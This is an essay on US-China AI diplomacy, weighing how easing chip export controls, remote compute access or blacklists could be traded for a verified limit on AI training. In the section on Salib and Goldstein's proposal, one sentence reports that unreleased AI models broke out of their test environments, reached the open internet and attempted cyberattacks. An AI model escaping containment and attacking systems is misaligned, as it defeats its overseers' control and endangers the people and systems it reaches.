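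Some people conclude that Washington should keep its lead modest. One version of this argument is that selling China some chips stops Beijing from making self-sufficiency its first priority. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* rejects this version as too clever, partly because China would probably use the American chips and develop its own as well. Beijing's behaviour over the H200 supports that objection.

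A less drastic response to a growing American lead is to refuse to sign anything. Anthropic expects a large lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, and the five cases show how that might work. If Chinese leaders believed another year of controls would widen the gap from 8 to 14, they would do better to accept a freeze now than a year later. But if they expect Huawei to catch up, or the controls to leak, waiting hurts them less and may bring a better offer. They may also doubt that Washington would stop at 14 once the controls had proved so effective.

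Americans whose main concern is safety have a reason to want an agreement before then. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. On that estimate, even a deal that let China catch up could allow far more time for safety work than the current lead can.

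## Could easing the controls work as a reciprocal step?

Americans who want an AI agreement with China need something to offer, and Chinese officials have complained about the export controls for four years. Relaxing the controls could be a reciprocal step, a concession made in return for another or to invite one. But the controls protect the American lead in compute, so Washington would give up some of its bargaining power by relaxing them.

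The two governments have never made such an exchange over AI. The nearest precedent is the trade truce of autumn 2025, in which Washington suspended a rule about blacklisted companies and Beijing suspended controls on rare earths.

### Four positions on the controls

Some people would ease the controls before any negotiation, to show good faith. They argue that Washington already has plenty of leverage over China and that the two countries lack trust. Ending a hostile measure doesn't fully restore trust, but it does more good than continuing it. When President Trump partly reversed his tariffs in April 2025, share prices partly recovered, although investors knew he might change his mind again. Relations between the two countries have also recovered from much worse. Their soldiers fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, yet in 2000 the United States granted China permanent normal trade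 relations. The Effective Altruism Forum writer alesziegler adds that the controls weaken China's incentive to avoid military aggression, and thinks this harm outweighs their benefits even if superintelligence is not near.

Defenders of the controls reply that countries disarm as part of a treaty, not before it, so they would give up the controls only in a verified deal. They argue that if Washington equalised compute first, China would be better placed to race and have less reason to accept a pause. They also think the diplomatic damage is already done, so lifting the controls now would give up the American advantage without recovering much goodwill.

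Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a deal that might justify the exchange. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous kinds of research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. Verification is a key part of the plan because the two sides don't trust each other.

Keeping the controls as leverage for a deal helps only a government that intends to use them that way, and no administration has offered a deal. Biden's officials did not impose the controls to obtain a pause, and Trump has dismissed calls to slow down. Meanwhile, the controls continue to erode trust. These are strong reasons not to present the current controls as a step towards a pause, but weaker reasons to lift them, because lifting them would leave a later president who wanted a deal with less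 to trade.

Others would keep the controls out of AI talks altogether. McGuire wants Washington to tighten them while the talks go on, because he believes Beijing uses safety talks to seek technology. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants to protect the talks from the economic contest because she thinks each country needs to know what the other fears about AI and how it is managing the danger. Leaving chips off the agenda evidently doesn't remove Chinese suspicion, though, since she also reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China.

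Keeping the chip controls separate has worked so far in talks about accidents, which leave both countries' positions unchanged. It would be much harder in talks about a cap on training. A limit on compute is partly a limit on chips, and Chinese negotiators would ask why they should accept one from a government that was also restricting their chip supply.

The remaining argument for easing the controls is commercial. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) argued that AI progress had levelled off, so the controls mainly cost American companies sales and left China's market to Chinese suppliers. It accepted that strict controls might make sense if superintelligence were close and could be built only with the best American chips, because delaying China by a few years could then give the United States a permanent advantage.

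That premise did not last. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, AI kept improving quickly, and by December Rhodium Group thought that models able to build their successors without human help might be near. By the commentary's own reasoning, this strengthened the case for strict controls.

Jensen Huang's version of the commercial argument doesn't depend on a plateau. According to Rhodium Group, he and his allies expect tighter controls to speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American compute. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under Biden, rejected this kind of reasoning in a discussion published by the law firm Covington (2026). He said chip companies had many other markets, and that selling American technology to China would only give it a foundation for its own. Beijing's rationing of the H20 and H200 supports Estevez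 at least to the extent that it shows China pursuing self-reliance even when American chips were on offer.

Easing the controls for commercial reasons also gives away a concession that US negotiators might later want to trade. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that Trump secured the October 2025 truce without offering chips, then approved H200 sales six weeks later and apparently received nothing from China in return.

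### Salib's proposal to trade throttling for pacing

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, starts from a premise that many Chinese critics of Amodei would accept: China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. The article appeared on October 6, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. By then, unreleased models had broken out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. Salib and Goldstein conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

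In the article's subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", "trade" seems to be a verb. Washington would give up throttling, presumably its power to hold back Chinese AI by restricting compute, in exchange for pacing.

A threat to tighten export controls works by making it worse for Beijing to have no deal. Suppose China is eight months behind and expects to catch up if both countries keep racing. It would then have little reason to sign a deal that fixed the gap at eight months. McGuire estimates that much tighter controls could stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months. If Beijing believed Washington would impose them unless the two countries reached a deal, it would compare any deal with being up to two years behind, and many more deals would look attractive.

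On that arithmetic alone, Beijing should prefer even a permanent eight-month gap to a 24-month one. But the argument also assumes that no Chinese government would agree to stay in second place permanently. If that is right, Washington has to combine the threat with terms that let China catch up, such as a common ceiling.

For the threat to work, Beijing also has to believe that Washington will tighten the controls if China refuses to sign and won't if it signs. The November 2026 rule on remote access probably made further tightening more believable. But Washington imposed that rule without asking for any limit on Chinese AI, so it lost a measure it could have threatened and got no concession in return.

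McGuire also recommends pressure, but for a very different deal. He expects that if China were far behind, it would come to see talks as worthwhile if they put even modest limits on American AI. China would have little leverage, and it would keep its promises because the United States could use its superior models to catch cheating. This deal depends on the United States staying ahead after the signing, which Salib and Goldstein think China will refuse to accept. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist describes hearing something closer to their view in Beijing. When he mentioned how the United States and the Soviet Union had built up nuclear coordination, his Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

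The biggest weakness of Salib's approach is that the threat would look to Beijing just like the plan the *Global Times* attributed to Amodei, to choke China first and negotiate later. Only the terms offered at the end would differ, so Washington would need to state them early and publicly. China can also make its own threats, as it did with rare earths in 2025.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) earlier proposed that both countries back a single laboratory that would be the best in the world. Neither country would then be second, and neither would have to threaten the other. But the two governments would have to share what may be their most valuable technology, and neither has shown any interest in doing that.

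### What makes a concession worth offering

A concession can show that Washington is serious only if Beijing values it and Washington gives something up to make it. A government with no intention of slowing down could just as easily offer a concession that required no sacrifice. Washington also has to say what it expects in return, because otherwise China can accept the concession without reciprocating. Finally, Washington must be able to withdraw the concession if China breaks the bargain, but not whenever a US official changes their mind, because Beijing will offer little in return for relief that might end next month.

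Washington could ease the controls in five ways. It could state what it wants in return for any of them, so the table compares them on the other points.

| Concession | Value to Beijing | Cost to Washington | If China breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Moderate, since it rations them | More compute in China, partly offset by sales | Shipments stop, but delivered chips stay |
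| Chipmaking tools | Very high | A stronger Chinese chip industry for many years | Tools stay, but parts and servicing can stop |
| High-bandwidth memory | High | More and better Chinese AI chips | Supply stops, apart from stockpiles |
| Remote access to data centres | Fairly high | More compute for Chinese companies | Access can stop at once |
| Removal from blacklists | High for the companies concerned | Depends on the company | Washington can list them again |

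The H200 sales show how selling finished chips can fail as a signal. Washington asked for no change in AI policy in return and took a quarter of the revenue, so the offer looked more like a sale than a concession. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) complained that the United States got little for chips that China didn't want. A better chip, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, would be worth more to Beijing but would also do more damage if the deal failed.

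Chipmaking tools matter more to China's long-term plans. Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, are the hardest to replace. According to Tech Policy Press, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, reached the 7-nanometre generation with older machines by exposing the silicon several times. It has reportedly made 5-nanometre chips too, but at high cost and with many defects. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* found that China had been unable to reduce its dependence on foreign companies for advanced lithography.

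Chipmaking tools should come near the end of a long agreement, if at all. Offering them early is dangerous because they can keep making chips for a decade after a deal collapses. Washington also couldn't offer the most advanced lithography machines alone, because a Dutch company, ASML, makes them and the Dutch government controls their export.

High-bandwidth memory is easier to ration. Every new AI chip needs its own supply, so Washington could license enough for a few months at a time and stop if China broke its promises. Beijing might value such licenses highly, since Huawei depends on foreign memory. Chinese companies would have reason to stockpile, but a cap on quantities could limit this. South Korean companies produce much of this memory, so Seoul would also have to cooperate.

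Remote access is the easiest of the five to take back. The chips stay in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and the operator can disconnect a customer the same day. The November rule applies, as Morrison Foerster explain, once a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of performance on the American scale. An H200 scores about 15,800, which gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

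chips across one data centre or several linked ones. Frontier training takes many thousands, so any serious Chinese project would exceed the limit. Washington could raise the limit or grant licences in return for a Chinese commitment on AI. It also has a deadline to work with: data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

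The right officials are already involved. BIS issued the remote access rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its writing, and Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI dialogue with Beijing. Still, remote access currently offers little protection from arbitrary decisions. The rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026). A useful offer would need written grounds for cutting off access and a notice period. Chinese developers might also hesitate to train their best models on machines that an American company could inspect.

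Removing a company from the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, is a modest step that both governments understand. China has its own lists, so both sides could remove names at the same time. The effect on AI would usually be small, because a company that left the list would still need a licence for advanced chips, as every Chinese buyer does. Delisting is therefore suitable for a first exchange but too small a concession to trade for a cap on training.

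### The autumn 2025 truce

On September 30, 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies that listed firms own. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that this Affiliates Rule automatically applies the same restrictions to any company in which listed firms together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. For example, if one listed firm owned 30 percent of a chip designer and another owned 20 percent, American suppliers would have to treat the designer as if it were on the list. Previously, a listed firm could often keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not named.

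Beijing answered on October 9 by dramatically widening the export controls it had introduced on some rare earths in April. It also added controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). American carmakers, weapons manufacturers and electronics companies depend on Chinese rare earths, and replacing the supply would take years.

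Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month and agreed to de-escalate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms, several of which pair a US concession with a Chinese one.

| Washington agreed to | Beijing agreed to |
|---|---|
| Suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year | Suspend the October 9 controls |
| Cut tariffs imposed over fentanyl by 10 percentage points | Restrict exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl |
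| Suspend measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding for a year | Remove its retaliation over shipbuilding |
| Keep its higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended | Suspend retaliatory tariffs announced since March |

China also promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028, to end its investigations of American chip companies, and to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. The White House did not say it suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for any particular Chinese promise, but the law firm Wiley wrote in *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal* that Washington suspended the rule "in return for" the delay of China's October controls.

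BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule from November 10, 2025, and in the same document scheduled its return for November 10, 2026, unless someone acted to prevent it. Beijing likewise paused its measures for a fixed period rather than repealing them. Each government could therefore let its restrictions return without a new decision if the other failed to deliver, and each had a date by which to judge whether the other had done so.

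Neither government let its restrictions return. On November 9, 2026, Beijing extended its rare earth pause to January 10, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American suspension to the same day. China also kept its export controls on 16 American organisations suspended, although exporters still had to apply for licences to supply them, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

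The remote access rule came a week later. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but on November 24 it extended another part of the truce, its pause on a near-total ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (王, 2026) gives the new end date as January 27, 2027. China had announced the ban in December 2024, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. So far, the truce has survived a significant new American control.

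The truce shows that Washington and Beijing can trade export controls for export controls, but they largely undid a recent escalation. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule after six weeks, and China's October controls were even newer. Washington gave up none of the chip controls it had relied on since 2022. Compliance was also easy to check because American manufacturers know whether their rare earths have arrived, whereas nobody can check a promise about a training run that way.

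The episode gives some support to Salib's idea of a conditional threat, since each government gave up a measure to get rid of the other's. It also shows how quickly threats can spread beyond AI. Beijing responded to a rule about company ownership by targeting minerals that the whole American economy needs, instead of making concessions on ownership. It would probably respond similarly if Washington threatened to throttle its AI industry.

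Washington may have damaged its own case by treating a security rule as negotiable. BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule for national security reasons, then suspended it as part of a package that also covered soybeans. This gave strong evidence to Chinese officials who call national security a pretext. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* makes a related criticism from the American side, accusing the administration of auctioning access to technology without a coherent strategy. Beijing may also have learned from the suspension that retaliation works.

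But anyone who hopes to exchange chip controls for limits on AI needs some of the controls to be negotiable. If Washington relaxed one in return for a verified cap on dangerous AI, it would be exchanging one kind of security for another, and it could say so openly. It could not say the same of a deal for soybean sales, which would not make anyone safer from Chinese weapons.

The Chinese experts quoted in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) wanted Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. Using new restrictions as leverage is a fair description of both what Salib recommends and what Beijing did on October 9.

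### What each government can now offer

China now has AI export controls of its own that it could ease in return. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing abroad any model that contains restricted technology, but not using such a model through a website, app or programming interface. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and offers simpler licences for other open-source exports. Public consultation closed on November 15, and exporters already have to register certain transfers while they wait for the final rules.

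The draft makes a more symmetrical bargain possible, in which each country eases restrictions on the other's access to its AI technology. American companies would have something to gain, since some already use Chinese models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists Airbnb, Perplexity and DoorDash among them. The American government would value the concession much less, since it has ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. The exemptions also mean that Beijing is withholding fairly little so far.

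The draft may be more useful as common ground. The ministry said the draft was partly meant to prevent misuse, including of AI systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. American officials worry about the same thing. MacCarthy proposes that auditors test all models before release for dangers in hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that the two governments begin by sharing information about risks and tests. None of this would require changing the chip controls. The draft also weakens China's argument that restricting AI exports on security grounds is illegitimate in principle, because China would be doing the same.

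Congress may soon limit the president's freedom to ease the controls. Two bills introduced in December 2025 would do this. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. The SAFE CHIPS Act would require the Commerce Department, for 30 months, to refuse licences for chips better than those China could already buy. Either bill will have to be reintroduced if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

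New bills to tighten the controls may do better than earlier ones. In November 2026 Huang resigned from Nvidia after leaks about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) called on lawmakers to act on the loopholes. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants legislation to keep advanced AI technology from China (Wilkins, 2026, *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*). Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican, expects support from both parties in the next Congress (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

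A law of this kind could make an American offer more credible. If Congress had to approve the easing, it would be harder for the president to obtain and for later presidents to reverse, so Beijing would have more reason to value it. But a flat ban would leave American negotiators with nothing to promise, and the threat of throttling works only if Washington can also promise to stop. Congress could avoid this problem by allowing relief when inspectors confirm that China is keeping to an agreed limit on AI. Neither of the 2025 bills was designed to do this.

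### If the deal fails

The main danger in easing the controls is that China could keep the benefits after a deal collapses. If Washington had persuaded Beijing to take Nvidia's whole stock of about 500,000 H200s as a goodwill gesture, Chinese companies would have gained compute equal to about half of what they owned at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and Washington could not have taken it back.

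Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much a gesture improves the chance of a deal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance is 10 percent if Washington keeps the controls and 15 percent if it eases them first. Call the value of a deal V and the harm from having strengthened a rival L. Easing first adds 5 percentage points to the chance of gaining V, but Washington suffers L in the 85 percent of cases where no deal follows. It comes out ahead only if

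0.05 × V > 0.85 × L

so the deal has to be worth more than 17 times the harm. Somebody who thinks that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone may well believe this. Somebody who worries mainly about the Chinese military won't, and the two could disagree about easing first even if they agreed about everything Beijing was likely to do. The calculation looks much better for remote access, because Washington can switch it off and L is smaller.

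Verification could reduce the risk, but people who have studied it disagree about whether it is possible. McGuire thinks nobody could verify an agreement to limit China's AI. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, reply that the two countries could verify an agreement without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Auditors could see what a computation was for, which a power meter can't show. They could still miss a secret government project, although a very large one would be hard to hide.

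Even perfect inspections would not stop China from leaving the agreement openly and using every chip it had received. Inspectors can warn of cheating, but they can't recover the chips. Washington could limit this danger by releasing chips in instalments. If it released 50,000 every three months and inspectors reported before each delivery, China could gain only one or two deliveries by cheating, rather than half a million chips. Beijing would get similar protection if its own limits on AI took effect in stages.

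Some American supporters of strict controls want chips that can report where they are. American Compass's *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* recommends mandatory location verification for controlled chips and chipmaking equipment. In a deal, the same technology could show whether chips had left an inspected site, which would make it safer for Washington to supply them. But Chinese regulators cited American proposals for location tracking when they questioned Nvidia about back doors in the H20. Such a deal would require Beijing to accept a feature that it has treated as a reason to distrust American chips.
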